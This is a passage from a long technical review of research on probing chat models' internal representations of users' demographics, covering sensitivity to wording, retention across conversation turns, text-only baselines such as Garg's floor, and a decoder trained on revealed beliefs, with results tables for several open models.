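Luxury words such as "five-star" changed the predicted SES class in 6 of 10 pairs, while budget words such as "cheapest" changed it in only 1 of 16. The samples are small, but chance alone would produce a gap that wide only about once in 200 tries. The author wonders whether the gap comes from how luxury and budget language appear in the training text, or from the people whose ratings shaped the model's later training. A simpler possible explanation is that neutral messages already sit closer to the boundary with "upper" than to the one with "lower". The number of changed predictions can't distinguish between these explanations.

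More complex grammar raised the education reading. Writing in lowercase or leaving out punctuation flipped it downward in 7% of pairs, and typos did so in 8%. Expanding contractions ("I am" for "I'm") and switching between American and British spelling had almost no effect on any attribute. None of these probes reads nationality, so the spelling result is consistent with the football example of Jin and colleagues, in which "colour" suggests a British user.

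### From the edited words to the last token

To find out where in the network an edit takes effect, the author uses activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. For example, two messages might be identical except that one has an emoji. The author runs both and, one layer at a time, overwrites the activations at the shared tokens in one run with those from the other. If the gap between the two gender readings remains, the information was still at the emoji after that layer. If the gap disappears, the information had already moved into the shared tokens.

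In the early layers, the information is around the edited words. It then spreads to the rest of the message and reaches the last token, where the probes read it. The median crossing point is around layer 16 of the model's 28 for emojis and statements about the user, and around layer 6 for contractions and similar changes in formality.

The path is unsurprising, since a probe at the last token can respond to an earlier word only if information from that word reaches it. The depth is more interesting because a crossing at layer 16 gives the network time to process the emoji before passing anything on. That fits an inference about the user somewhat better than a plain copy of the symbol. But the patching covered only the ten pairs in each category that moved the probes most, and it tracked the probe's reading, not the model's answer. Contractions hardly moved the probes at all, so the layer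 6 figure describes the path of a very small signal.

### The same pattern in four models

This is one author's post, and its main results come from a small model, but the author repeated the whole experiment on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, with newly trained probes for each. Ten kinds of edit and five attributes give 50 effects per model. The rank correlation with the original model, which is 1 if two models put the 50 effects in the same order, was 0.91 for Gemma, 0.88 for Llama 3.1 and 0.92 for OLMo. All 31 effects that the author compared had the same direction in all four models. The sizes varied more. The z-score for the effect of emojis on the gender estimate was 22.4 in Gemma, 9.9 in Llama 3.1 and 9.4 in OLMo.

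This agreement is less impressive if all four sets of probes were trained on the same role-played conversations, as they presumably were. If GPT-3.5 gave its simulated women more emojis than its simulated men, every probe trained on those conversations would associate emojis with women, whichever model it reads. This is plausible because *How High Is 0.6?* found that the wording of these conversations predicts the attributes almost as well as the probes do. Counting the emojis in each class of the training data would be a quick check.

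### Husbands, wives and the male default

Some of the readings are odd. The probe classifies "My husband and I" as male at 0.97, higher than a neutral question or "My wife and I", which scores 0.95. After a commenter questioned this, the author ran more tests and found that the husband phrasing consistently scores about 0.56 logits more male than the wife phrasing. Yet the probe classifies "I have a husband" as female. Mentioning a brother, a sister or someone's first name also shifts the reading toward that person's gender, so the probe is partly detecting the gender of people mentioned in the message. The author expects larger models not to show this effect.

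The gender probe thus fails the kind of test that Viégas and Wattenberg's SES probe passed in the Rolls-Royce comparison. Its training data may be the reason. When Paul Bouchaud and Pedro Ramaciotti trained the probes for *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, they included other people in the training sentences, for example "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich". A probe that reacts to any mention of wealth gets such sentences wrong, so training favors signals specific to the user. They then tested the probes on messages written to mislead them, such as one from a pregnant woman to whom a poor Black man had given his seat at the bus stop, and report that the probes still performed well. So in their four models, a probe can separate information about the user from information about other people, at least when its training requires it to.

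Another commenter suggested that the male default belongs to the probe and not to the model, since a probe adds the same constant to every score. The author replied that the training data had equal numbers of men and women, and that Llama-3.2-3B also chose "male" 78% of the time when asked for the user's gender after one neutral message, compared with 85% for the probe. Neither reply rules this out. Balanced data keep the probe from favoring either gender on simulated men and women, but a neutral message resembles neither group. And a question with only two permitted answers will produce some preference even if the model has no estimate.

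There are hints of a similar lean in other models when researchers prompt them for a guess. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek and colleagues found that Kimi K2.6 guessed "male" too often for the authors of real conversations. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) had an open-weight model infer demographics from people's chat histories after removing everything they had explicitly disclosed about themselves. For gender and country, the median user's history gave the answer away within its first 5%, the smallest portion tested. Age took a median of 70%. On average, the model needed 21% of the history to identify a man and 37% to identify a woman. A male starting guess would produce exactly this gap, because it is correct for men from the outset. (Even 5% of a long history can be many messages, so the result says little about the first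 one.)

### Six rounds about food and hobbies

*Reading Between the Prompts* provides the most detailed measurements of later turns. Neplenbroek and colleagues built 14,000 conversations from templates for Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Each conversation opens with an introduction and continues for six rounds, with the model writing its own replies. In every round, the simulated user mentions a food, drink, hobby or character trait and asks for advice. A typical message begins "I often eat miso soup, it's my favorite food" and asks what else to try.

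The team collected 404 items that go with a stereotype, most of them from social science articles. Beer stands for men, for example, miso soup for Asian users and going to the mall for teenagers. Bread, water and watching movies serve as neutral items. The researchers varied the introduction and the topics separately, which gives four types of conversation:

| Type | Introduction | Topics | What it tests |
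|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, neutral | Reveals nothing | Neutral | The baseline |
| Unknown, stereotype | Reveals nothing | Stereotypes of one group | Whether topics alone create an estimate |
| Explicit, neutral | States a group, such as "I am a 16-year-old" | Neutral | Whether a stated identity lasts |
| Explicit, clash | States a group | Stereotypes of a different group | Whether topics override the statement |

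The researchers took readings after the introduction and after one, three and six further rounds. For each reading they temporarily added the Harvard team's sentence, "I think the gender of this user is" or its equivalent, and applied their probes, which had learned from the introductions alone. They also measured surprisal at the same point:

surprisal(word) = −log P(word | conversation and added sentence).

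The group with the lowest surprisal is the one whose name the model assigns the highest probability as the next word. This measure needs no training, so it is a useful check on the probes.

### How well a stated identity lasts

When users say which group they belong to and then talk about neutral topics, the information mostly lasts. All the probes start at 100% accuracy. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which each measure still gives the stated group after six rounds, with the probe's figure first and surprisal's second.

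| Attribute | Gemma | Llama | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 87 / 89 | 99 / 92 | 67 / 87 |
| Gender | 94 / 69 | 94 / 77 | 44 / 90 |
| Race | 100 / 92 | 91 / 99 | 75 / 72 |
| SES | 100 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 92 / 100 |

Llama's probes stay above 90% on every attribute, while OLMo's fall to 67% for age and 44% for gender. The surprisal figures suggest that OLMo still has the gender information when its probe fails to read it. After six rounds with users who introduced themselves as female, the probe gave the right gender in only 9% of conversations, but a female term was the most likely of the gender words in 99.6% of the same conversations. The probe probably fails because a conversation about bread and movies produces activations unlike those of the greetings it was trained on.

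Direct questions are an even worse guide to what a model retains. When the simulated user asked Gemma "What is my socio-economic status?" right after the introduction, its answer named the right group 61% of the time. After six rounds it never did, though the probe still read the group correctly in 99.8% of conversations. Across the three models, most failures on such questions were refusals or answers that named no group.

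### When the user states nothing

After an introduction that reveals nothing about the user, the probes correctly predict "no information". Six neutral rounds later, some predictions have changed. The age probe predicts "child" in every such conversation with Gemma and in 90% of those with Llama. The probes are probably again inaccurate on text that differs from their training data. Another possibility is that remarks like "I am really into watching movies" sound childlike.

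In the same conversations, the direction of the gender default depends on the model and the method. With a "no information" class available, the gender probe classifies the user as male in fewer than 1% of neutral conversations with Llama 3.1 8B and in about 2% with OLMo. With Gemma, it classifies the user as male in 61% and female in 36%. When measured by surprisal, the most likely gender word is female in every neutral conversation with Llama and in about three quarters of those with Gemma, but male in 85% of those with OLMo. The Llama result fits the mostly female main characters in the stories that Choi and colleagues got from Llama-3.1 models. The figure of 0.94 describes one kind of probe on one small model, so it is poor evidence that chatbots in general assume their users are men.

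Stereotyped topics can lead a model to form an estimate even when the user has stated nothing, but how often this happens differs greatly between models. The next table gives the percentage of conversations in which the probe predicts the stereotyped group after six rounds, first with neutral topics and then with stereotyped ones.

| Stereotyped group | Gemma | Llama | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 7 → 99 | 0 → 25 | 0 → 0 |
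| Hispanic | 0 → 89 | 0 → 54 | 0 → 5 |
| Female | 36 → 93 | 0 → 20 | 0 → 0 |
| Male | 61 → 72 | 0 → 11 | 2 → 11 |
| High SES | 19 → 66 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

OLMo seems almost unaffected by stereotyped topics, partly because the probe misses some of the effect. Topics stereotyped as female left its gender probe at zero but raised the share of conversations in which a female word was the most likely from 16% to 74%. When users asked directly, with questions like "What is my race?", all three models named the stereotyped group in at most about 2% of cases. Indirect requests revealed more. After a conversation full of stereotypically Asian topics, Llama wrote a story about the user's own cultural festival and filled it with Korean street food and K-pop.

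### When topics override a statement

Stating a group at the start reduces the effect of stereotypes on the model's estimate but doesn't eliminate it. In all three models, stereotypes affected the gender estimate most. When a user introduced herself as a woman and then brought up stereotypically male topics, Llama's probe classified her as female in 55% of conversations and as male in 39%. With neutral topics, the figures were 91% and under 1%. Similarly, when a user introduced himself as a man and then brought up stereotypically female interests, Gemma's probe classified him as male in 56% of conversations and as female in 41%.

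Gemma's estimates of users' race were even less stable. When users said they were Black and then discussed stereotypically Hispanic topics, the probe predicted "Hispanic" in 74% of conversations and "Black" in 24%. Estimates of age and social class were more stable. When users mentioned a low income and then discussed upper-class interests, the probe still predicted low socioeconomic status in 90% of conversations with Gemma. Steering the activations toward the stated group largely reversed the effect of the conflicting topics.

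A careful human listener would hardly ever make this mistake. Suppose that each of six hobbies is twice as common among women as among men. If the hobbies are independent, they multiply the odds that the user is a woman by 2⁶, or 64. But people who write "I am a man" are very rarely women. If that statement alone makes the odds 1,000 to 1 that the user is a man, they are still about 16 to 1 after all six hobbies. A reading near even odds therefore gives the statement far too little weight, or the hobbies far too much, and looks more like a running tally of associations than a record of what the user said.

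The conversations also contain unusually many cues, with six in a row that point to the same group. Real users rarely talk like that, and the team's later study of real conversations found demographics much harder to read. The 14,000 conversations show how stereotyped topics can affect these models, but give little indication of how often they do.

### Why later readings need care

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured better retention. In their tests, simulated users disclosed their gender, race and class in the first message and then continued an ordinary conversation. Probes trained on first-turn activations kept predicting these attributes over more than five turns, with what they call "minimal decay". The four models included a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, a smaller relative of the model whose probes did badly in the other study. Differences between the probes may explain much of the gap.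 Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used only two values per attribute, varied the wording of their training prompts more and translated a quarter of them into other languages, all of which should make a probe less dependent on the exact form of a greeting. Both studies used scripted disclosures. The Harvard team also tracked accuracy turn by turn in a trial with 19 people, who could write freely.

A more worrying possibility is that the meaning of a direction changes during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B, for factuality and not for demographics. They fitted a linear classifier φ that separates true from false answers to yes-or-no questions, and summarized how well it works at each point in a conversation with a margin:

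margin = Σ [φ(question, true answer) − φ(question, false answer)].

The margin is positive when true answers score higher than false ones. In a conversation about whether the model is conscious, the margin stayed roughly the same for general science questions but turned negative for questions about that topic. On those questions, the classifier scored the answers it had originally marked as false above those it had marked as true. This happened even when the researchers replayed a script that a different model had produced, and although they had trained the classifier to withstand a simple instruction to give the opposite of every correct answer.

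If user attributes behave the same way, a probe trained on first messages could be reliable at first but misleading by the tenth turn, especially when the conversation is about that attribute. Nobody has shown such a reversal for age or gender. In OLMo, the gender probe lost the signal for women, which is a milder failure than a reversal. But a dashboard that displays a probe's output after every turn depends on the direction keeping the same meaning throughout the conversation.

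### Carried forward or looked up again

The persistence of a reading doesn't establish where the information is between turns. A transformer computes each token's activations once and doesn't revise them. The last token of a user's seventh message starts out representing only itself, so any information about the user has to reach it through attention, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. That information could come directly from the first message, looked up again at every turn, or from an estimate formed at the tokens in between and passed along. In both cases, when a user corrects a wrong guess, the old activations remain and the correction can only outweigh them.

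Kamdar (2025), in *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?*, tested these two routes in Qwen3-8B, using users' beliefs about the world rather than their demographics. The experiment used 121 claims that people often get wrong, such as that the Great Wall of China is visible from space. GPT-5-mini played users who thought a claim was true, thought it was false or were unsure. Their first message conveyed this without saying "I believe". The conversation then went off topic for three to six turns before the user asked a neutral question about the claim. Across 1,452 examples, with separate claims for training and testing, a linear probe at the last token of that question identified the user's belief with 81.7% accuracy. A classifier that used only word frequencies reached 57.9%.

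Kamdar then blocked attention from that last token to the part of the first message that conveyed the belief, in every layer, and retrained the probe under the same restriction. Accuracy fell to between 38% and 40%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing among three options. The tokens in between could still draw on the first message, and the last token could still draw on them. If they had carried the belief along in an easily readable form, the probe should have found it. A second probe, for whether the claim is actually true, stayed above 80%, so the block had not simply disabled the last token. (That probe has an easier task, since the model can judge the claim from its own knowledge once the final question brings it up.)

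This is fairly good evidence that the model looked the belief up when it needed it. Kamdar notes that it doesn't rule out a persistent state, because the test covers only what a linear probe can read at one position. It is also one experiment on one 8-billion-parameter model. *Slot Machines* (2026) studies how language models keep track of several described characters at once. When the user and the chatbot took turns describing characters, information from the user remained readable further into later turns than information from the chatbot. But when they described themselves, the results were no different from those for invented characters, which gives no sign that the models keep facts about the user in a special place. If the models use the same machinery for everyone who appears in a conversation, confusions like the one about husbands are less surprising.

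Demographics could still work differently from beliefs. A user's belief about the Great Wall is irrelevant until the subject comes up again, so there is little reason to carry it through a discussion of recipes. Gender or social class could affect every answer, and the chatbot's replies may then contain traces of the estimate that the model can use when it processes later tokens. Kamdar also found no common direction for "the user believes this". The directions for different claims were nearly unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.15, where 1 means identical. For gender, by contrast, explicit statements and first names partly share a direction.

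The retention figures from the templated conversations don't distinguish between the two routes, because the added sentence prompts the model for the attribute and may trigger the lookup. They show that the models can recover a stated age after six rounds, but there may be no active estimate during an ordinary reply, such as a sandwich recommendation. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti read the last token without such a sentence, so their results are better evidence that the information is present during ordinary replies, but the model could still be looking it up afresh each time. Applying Kamdar's block to a conversation that opens with "I am a 16-year-old" would directly test whether it does.

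## Whether the probes read the model or only the text

If a program that only counts words can tell the Harvard team's simulated teenagers from its simulated retirees as accurately as a linear probe can, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the chat model has inferred anyone's age. The model's activations come from the same text, so the probe could score just as well by picking up only traces of words like "retired" as by reading a real estimate of the user's age.

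The Harvard conversations come close to this case, as independent researcher Pranjal Garg found in *How High Is 0.6?*, published in October 2026.

### A floor and a ceiling for probe scores

Garg proposes reading every probe score against two reference points. The researcher first names a target (here, the user's attribute), the full input (the conversation) and some restricted description of that input. The floor is the best score anyone can reach from the restricted description, and the ceiling is the best score from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom. A normalized score then gives the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

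U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

U is 1 when the probe recovers everything the input offers, and 0 when it does no better than the restricted description.

Garg tested the method on small transformers that combine the results of several scientific studies, a task for which both reference points can be calculated exactly. When the data became noisier, the raw probe score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, which on its own would suggest that the network's internal representation had got worse. But the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the noisier data contained less information to find, and U stayed at about 0.8.

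The calculation is rougher for chatbots. Nobody knows the true ceiling, so Garg sets it to 1. The floor also needs careful interpretation, because a full description of the wording contains practically everything in the conversation, and no network can add information to a text by processing it. The floor measures how much a classifier can learn about the label from wording, using the probe's training examples alone. The headroom is what a language model could add through computation or knowledge from its earlier training, such as the fact that people with granddaughters are rarely 25.

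Some well-known probes pass this test. Garg examined probes that read whether a statement is true. A word-based classifier trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations scored 0.49, about chance, while the published probes scored 0.97. Results were mixed for Othello-GPT, a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. A linear probe for whether each square is black, white or empty scored 0.74, below the 0.80 achievable from a record of who placed each disc, ignoring flips. When the labels were changed to "mine" and "theirs", a linear probe scored 0.99, compared with a baseline of 0.81.

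### The Harvard conversations, scored on wording alone

For the user attributes, the floor uses single words, pairs of adjacent words, and strings of two to four characters. TF-IDF weighting makes each count for more if it is frequent in the conversation and rare elsewhere. The floor uses no pretrained model. Garg also tried more complex classifiers, but a linear one, which computes a weighted sum as a probe does, did best every time.

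| Attribute | Floor (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe | U, reading | U, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.11 | −0.78 |
| Gender | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.27 | −0.09 |
| Education | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 | −0.24 | −1.17 |
| SES | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.14 | −0.43 |

Every reading probe scores within the floor's interval. The control probes, which read the model just before it replies, all score below the floor, and those for age and education score below its entire interval.

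Gender has the highest U. From the rounded figures,

U = (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25,

and the unrounded floor gives 0.27. So the probe covers about a quarter of the distance between word counting and perfection. But that quarter is only two percentage points of accuracy, measured on several hundred conversations. If the true floor were 0.89, the bottom of the interval, U would be 0.45, and if it were 0.94, U would be zero. Setting the ceiling to 1 also assumes that every conversation reveals its label. If some don't, the real ceiling is lower and a positive U should be higher. Garg therefore relies on the raw comparison for these attributes and not on U.

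A negative U means that the probe does worse than the word counter. The education control probe, at −1.17, falls below the floor by slightly more than the entire headroom, which is only about three points. It could score this low even if the model has information about education. The probe reads 5,120 numbers at a single token, and those numbers mainly serve to predict what comes next. They may well omit details of wording that a classifier with access to the whole conversation can use.

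Garg didn't rerun the probes, so the table compares published accuracies with floors from a new split of the data. A more direct test would check whether a classifier given both the word counts and the activations outperforms one given word counts alone. Garg ran this test for Othello but not for the user attributes. In Othello, the activations added 18 points for "mine" and "theirs" and nothing for black and white. The user attributes leave at most eight points of headroom, so the test might not reveal much about them.

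### Style of the generator or sign of the attribute

The cues are in what the simulated users write. A classifier that sees only their turns scores 0.91 to 0.98, about the same as one that also sees the chatbot's replies. To find out whether it was picking up signs of the attribute or habits of the model that wrote the conversations, Garg trained it on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on LLaMa2Chat's. The accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90. (The released education data contain no LLaMa2Chat conversations.)

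| Attribute | GPT-3.5 only | LLaMa2Chat only | Trained on GPT-3.5, tested on LLaMa2Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| SES | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Garg concludes that part of the cue is the generator's style. The age and SES figures support this, since the classifier loses five and seven points, respectively, when it is trained on the other generator's conversations. Gender shows the largest drop but supports the conclusion least. Even a classifier trained on LLaMa2Chat's own conversations scores only 0.77 on gender, so switching generators makes almost no difference. The men and women in LLaMa2Chat's conversations are apparently harder to tell apart by their wording.

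That makes the LLaMa2Chat gender conversations the most useful part of the dataset for testing the probes. Their headroom is 0.23, compared with 0.08 for the pooled data. A gender probe that scored 0.90 on those conversations alone would be clearly above the floor, and the Harvard team could calculate the probe's score from data it already has. The test would be complicated by the fact that LLaMa2Chat would be processing text it had generated.

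### The argument from depth

The floor also weakens the Harvard team's argument that accuracy rises with depth because the network infers something about the user. The words alone are enough to score 0.98 on age, so a lower score in an early layer can't mean that the words carry too little information. More likely, that information hasn't yet reached the token where the probe reads. The patching experiments in *What gives you away* found such a delay.

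Last-token probes for quite different targets show a similar curve across layers. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained probes for the truth of statements on seven sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the first layer, the probes were wrong 40% to 48% of the time, close to guessing. They were most accurate 64% to 80% of the way through the layers, and got worse after that. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) points out that the residual stream accumulates information, so a probe that scores well in a late layer may be reading something the network computed many layers earlier.

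A better baseline is the average of the input embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to each token before the first layer. This average includes every word in the text without relying on the model's layers to move information to the last token. *Represented but misread* (2026), which studies whether models represent who wrote a text, uses it as one of four baselines, alongside word counts, character counts and 14 surface statistics such as sentence length. If a user-attribute probe in a deep layer beat all four, the model's layers would have made information available that its input embeddings did not.

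### What a high floor leaves open

Garg concludes only that the published accuracies can't establish that LLaMa2Chat has a user model. They don't show that it lacks one either. The researchers had the conversations written to reveal each attribute, so the label is visible in the text. A word counter can tell from mentions of retirement and granddaughters that a user is older, but a person could reach the same conclusion without counting words.

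*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reaches the same position on a different problem. Its probes seemed to predict from a model's activations whether its written conclusions were correct. But for a model with 4 billion parameters, ten visible features of the answers, such as length and format, predicted this better. They scored 0.947 under strict grading, compared with 0.818 for the activations, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The model mostly failed by writing fragments, which can be spotted from the text alone. The study concludes that this kind of experiment can't show that the activations contain anything more than the text does, though they still might.

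### Two older limits of probing

Researchers were discussing the limits of probes well before anyone applied them to chatbot users. One limit is that a probe can learn to do the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that identify parts of speech. For comparison, they created a control task in which each word in the vocabulary has a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. Nothing in the language model corresponds to these labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

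| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good, but the second can memorize more. This supports the Harvard team's choice of linear probes, though 71% on random labels is still a lot of memorizing. It also shows that testing on held-out examples doesn't fully guard against memorization, because the same words appear in the training and test data. If simulated older adults keep mentioning granddaughters, a probe can learn that word in training and use it to classify new conversations.

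Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer of ELMo, an older language model, than on the second (97.2 against 96.6), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). They suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe uses this.

Control tasks are still a standard recommendation, for example in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), but researchers disagree about their design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controlled baselines, but objects that the ideal solution to a control task is pure memorization, which makes the task unlike real language. Control tasks also measure something different from Garg's floor. They measure how much a probe can memorize, while the floor measures how much the text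 reveals, and even a very selective probe can fail to beat it.

The other limit is that a network may not use the information a probe finds. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. Probes still read tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was 82.9% for the same design trained on sentences of mixed tense. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy for this design dropped to about 61%.

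Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties such as part of speech from the activations of the language model BERT and measured how much its word predictions suffered. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much removing it hurt the predictions. *Refit the Probe* (2026) gives an example from a 24-layer network that tracks matching brackets. Over the last few layers, the damage from deleting the probed direction fell from 46.3 to 0.7, while probe accuracy rose to 99%. But deleting a single direction does not test whether the network needs the information, as the paper's full title notes, because the information may also lie along other directions.

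### Data that would settle the matter

The most useful data would be conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute to a classifier trained only on the probe's training examples. One way to get them is to train on one kind of cue and test on another that shares no vocabulary with it, as in the truth experiment. For user attributes, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti come closest with their tests on names and occupations. A word counter trained on explicit statements such as "I'm a woman" would have no basis for classifying "Connor" or "Shanice".

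For Magistral 24B, the probes scored 0.989 for gender from first names and 0.984 for race from last names, where 0.5 is guessing. For occupations, the gender reading had a rank correlation of 0.79 to 0.87 with the actual share of women in each job across the three larger models. The class reading followed hourly wages less closely, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.70. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* reports no text floor, but it would probably be near chance for the names. These results are therefore much better evidence than the Harvard accuracies that the models add information beyond what is in the text.

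Their contribution could still be fairly simple. The vector for "Shanice" may already point in a female direction before the first layer, because of the words that appear near the name in the training text. The averaged embeddings from *Represented but misread* would be a good way to check this. A failed transfer test is also hard to interpret, because a model might represent stated and implied attributes differently, as Holmov and colleagues found in natural conversations.

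The probes' 89.5% accuracy in predicting Reddit commenters' gender also has no text-only baseline to compare it with, although Chen and colleagues call their analysis delicate because of confounding variables. Garg's word-based gender classifier scored only 0.76 when trained on one generator's text and tested on another's. The two figures come from different texts, so they aren't comparable. But anyone with both datasets could train Garg's classifier on the role-played conversations and test it on the same Reddit comments. A score of 65% would support the claim that the probes read more than the text, while a score of 88% would give that claim little support.

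Another approach is to test probes on messages whose wording suggests the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did this with probes that read which capabilities a request calls for. On 220 such requests, probes on Llama 3.1 8B reached 79% accuracy, compared with about 62% for word-sequence counts and a separate text-embedding model. The equivalent for social class might be "My sister is a surgeon and I clean her clinic" and "I'm a surgeon and my sister cleans my clinic". Counting single words would not show which user is the surgeon, since both messages mention a surgeon and cleaning. The Rolls-Royce comparison and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's bus-stop message are small tests of this kind.

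### Studies that measure only movement

Some studies edit a message and measure how far the probe's reading moves, rather than relying on accuracy. *What gives you away* does this with its 520 pairs, and Chen and colleagues do something similar by deleting one word at a time. The objection applies to these studies too, because adding an emoji would also change a word counter's output if the simulated women use more emojis.

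Comparing with random edits doesn't solve this, since a random edit would usually change a word counter's output very little too. The finding that an emoji's position hardly matters doesn't solve it either, because a classifier that ignores word order would give the same output wherever the emoji appeared.

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids part of the problem by checking whether larger internal shifts go with larger changes in the model's recommendations. For the emoji study, an easy first step would be to run the same 520 pairs through a word-based classifier trained on the same conversations. If its outputs shifted in the same pattern as the probe's, the sensitivity map would mostly describe how GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write when they role-play as men and women.

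## Methods that read what the model itself assumes

A probe trained on users' true attributes can outperform every text-only baseline and still fail to show what a chat model assumes about them. Suppose a model assumes the wrong gender for 20 out of 100 users. A perfect probe for true gender would be wrong about the model's assumption for those 20 users, who have the most reason to care about it.

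Two teams have therefore taken their labels from the model. Choi and colleagues, at the research group Transluce, use revealed beliefs, which they infer from the model's answers to ordinary requests. Holmov and colleagues use elicited beliefs, which the model states when asked directly.

### How to measure a revealed belief

To measure a revealed belief, Choi and colleagues add a follow-up request to a conversation, choosing one whose answer depends on the attribute. For gender, it might be what to wear to a friend's wedding. They sample several answers and pass each to a judge, GPT-4.1-mini, with a multiple-choice question about which gender the answer assumes. "None of the above" is one of the options. They repeat the question with the options in different orders and average the judge's probabilities over all N answers and M orders:

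p(a) = (1 / NM) · Σᵢ Σⱼ P(judge picks a | answer i, order j).

Suppose one answer recommends a floor-length dress, and the judge assigns 0.95 to "female". Another suggests "a suit or a cocktail dress", and the judge assigns 0.35 to "female" and most of the rest to "none of the above". The revealed belief for "female" is the average, 0.65. Averaging accounts for a model that tends toward an assumption but doesn't act on it in every answer.

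The request can distort the measurement, as it did with the stories whose main characters were almost always female. This was a serious obstacle with PRISM, a public collection of real conversations between chatbots and people who also described themselves in a survey. Only two requests worked well, one for a hypothetical Wikipedia infobox about the user and one for an obituary, and they worked only for gender in Llama-3.1-8B. The team kept a conversation only if both produced the same gender. Every request they tried for other attributes, or with Llama-3.1-70B, was heavily biased, so their revealed-belief measurements on real conversations cover only gender in the smaller model.

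### A training set of assumptions the model acts on

To get many more training examples, the team generated a dataset called SynthSys. It covers 80 attributes, from marital status to how often the user exercises, with 3 to 20 possible values each. A system prompt (an instruction given to the chatbot before the conversation) reveals the user's value for an attribute, and the user then asks a question whose answer depends on it. In one example, the system prompt mentions that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user asks how many calories to eat per day.

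A model may ignore such a hint. The team therefore measured the revealed belief for each pair of prompts. They kept a pair only if the value in the system prompt, a, came out as the most probable one and also satisfied

p(a) > p₀(a) + 0.01,

where p₀ is the revealed belief without the system prompt. The comparison with p₀ matters for attributes with a strong default. The models assume that users live in the US unless something suggests otherwise, so an answer that suits an American is no evidence that the hint had any effect. The filter kept about 79,000 of 399,000 pairs for the 8B model and 110,000 of 422,000 for the 70B model. The margin of 0.01 is small, though, so the hint may have made hardly any difference in some of the surviving pairs.

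The filter keeps only pairs in which the model's assumption matches the stated value, so a decoder trained on SynthSys has no examples of mistaken assumptions to learn from. Its ability to detect them depends on how well it generalizes.

### A decoder that answers in words

The decoder follows a design by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, who trained a language model to answer open-ended questions about activations. Choi and colleagues start with a copy of the chat model and train a small set of additional weights. Each training step works as follows:

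1. The chat model processes a system prompt and a user's message, and the software records the activations at the tokens of the user's message.
2. The decoder receives a row of question marks, one for each of those tokens, followed by a question about the user.
3. The software overwrites the decoder's activations at the question marks with the recorded ones.
4. Training adjusts the additional weights so that the decoder becomes more likely to give the answer that matches the revealed belief.

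The recording leaves out the system prompt, where the hint is, so the decoder has to use information that the chat model's attention layers carried from the system prompt into the user's message. One version of the decoder takes activations from a single middle layer, and another takes them from every layer. Neither is clearly better.

One decoder can answer questions about attributes it never saw in training, whereas each probe covers a single attribute. On six held-out attributes, including gender, age group and religion, the decoder mostly did at least as well as asking the chat model an open question. A decoder trained on all attributes also did better than probes trained on the same SynthSys data when the conversation format changed. That comparison somewhat favors the decoder, because it received the whole user message, while the probes received only the last five tokens before the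 reply.

A decoder trained on the general-purpose questions of Pan and colleagues did about as well at reading on PRISM as one trained on the special dataset, and only slightly worse on SynthSys. Training on unfiltered pairs gave results similar to or worse than training on filtered ones. Revealed beliefs may make better labels, but the filter also removes badly written examples, which could explain the difference.

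### Results on real conversations

The table gives the gender results on PRISM.

| Chat model | Method | Scored against | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Decoder | True gender | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Asking the model | True gender | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Decoder | Revealed belief | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Decoder | True gender | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Asking, open question | True gender | 26% |
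| Llama-3.1-70B | Asking, multiple choice | True gender | 6% |

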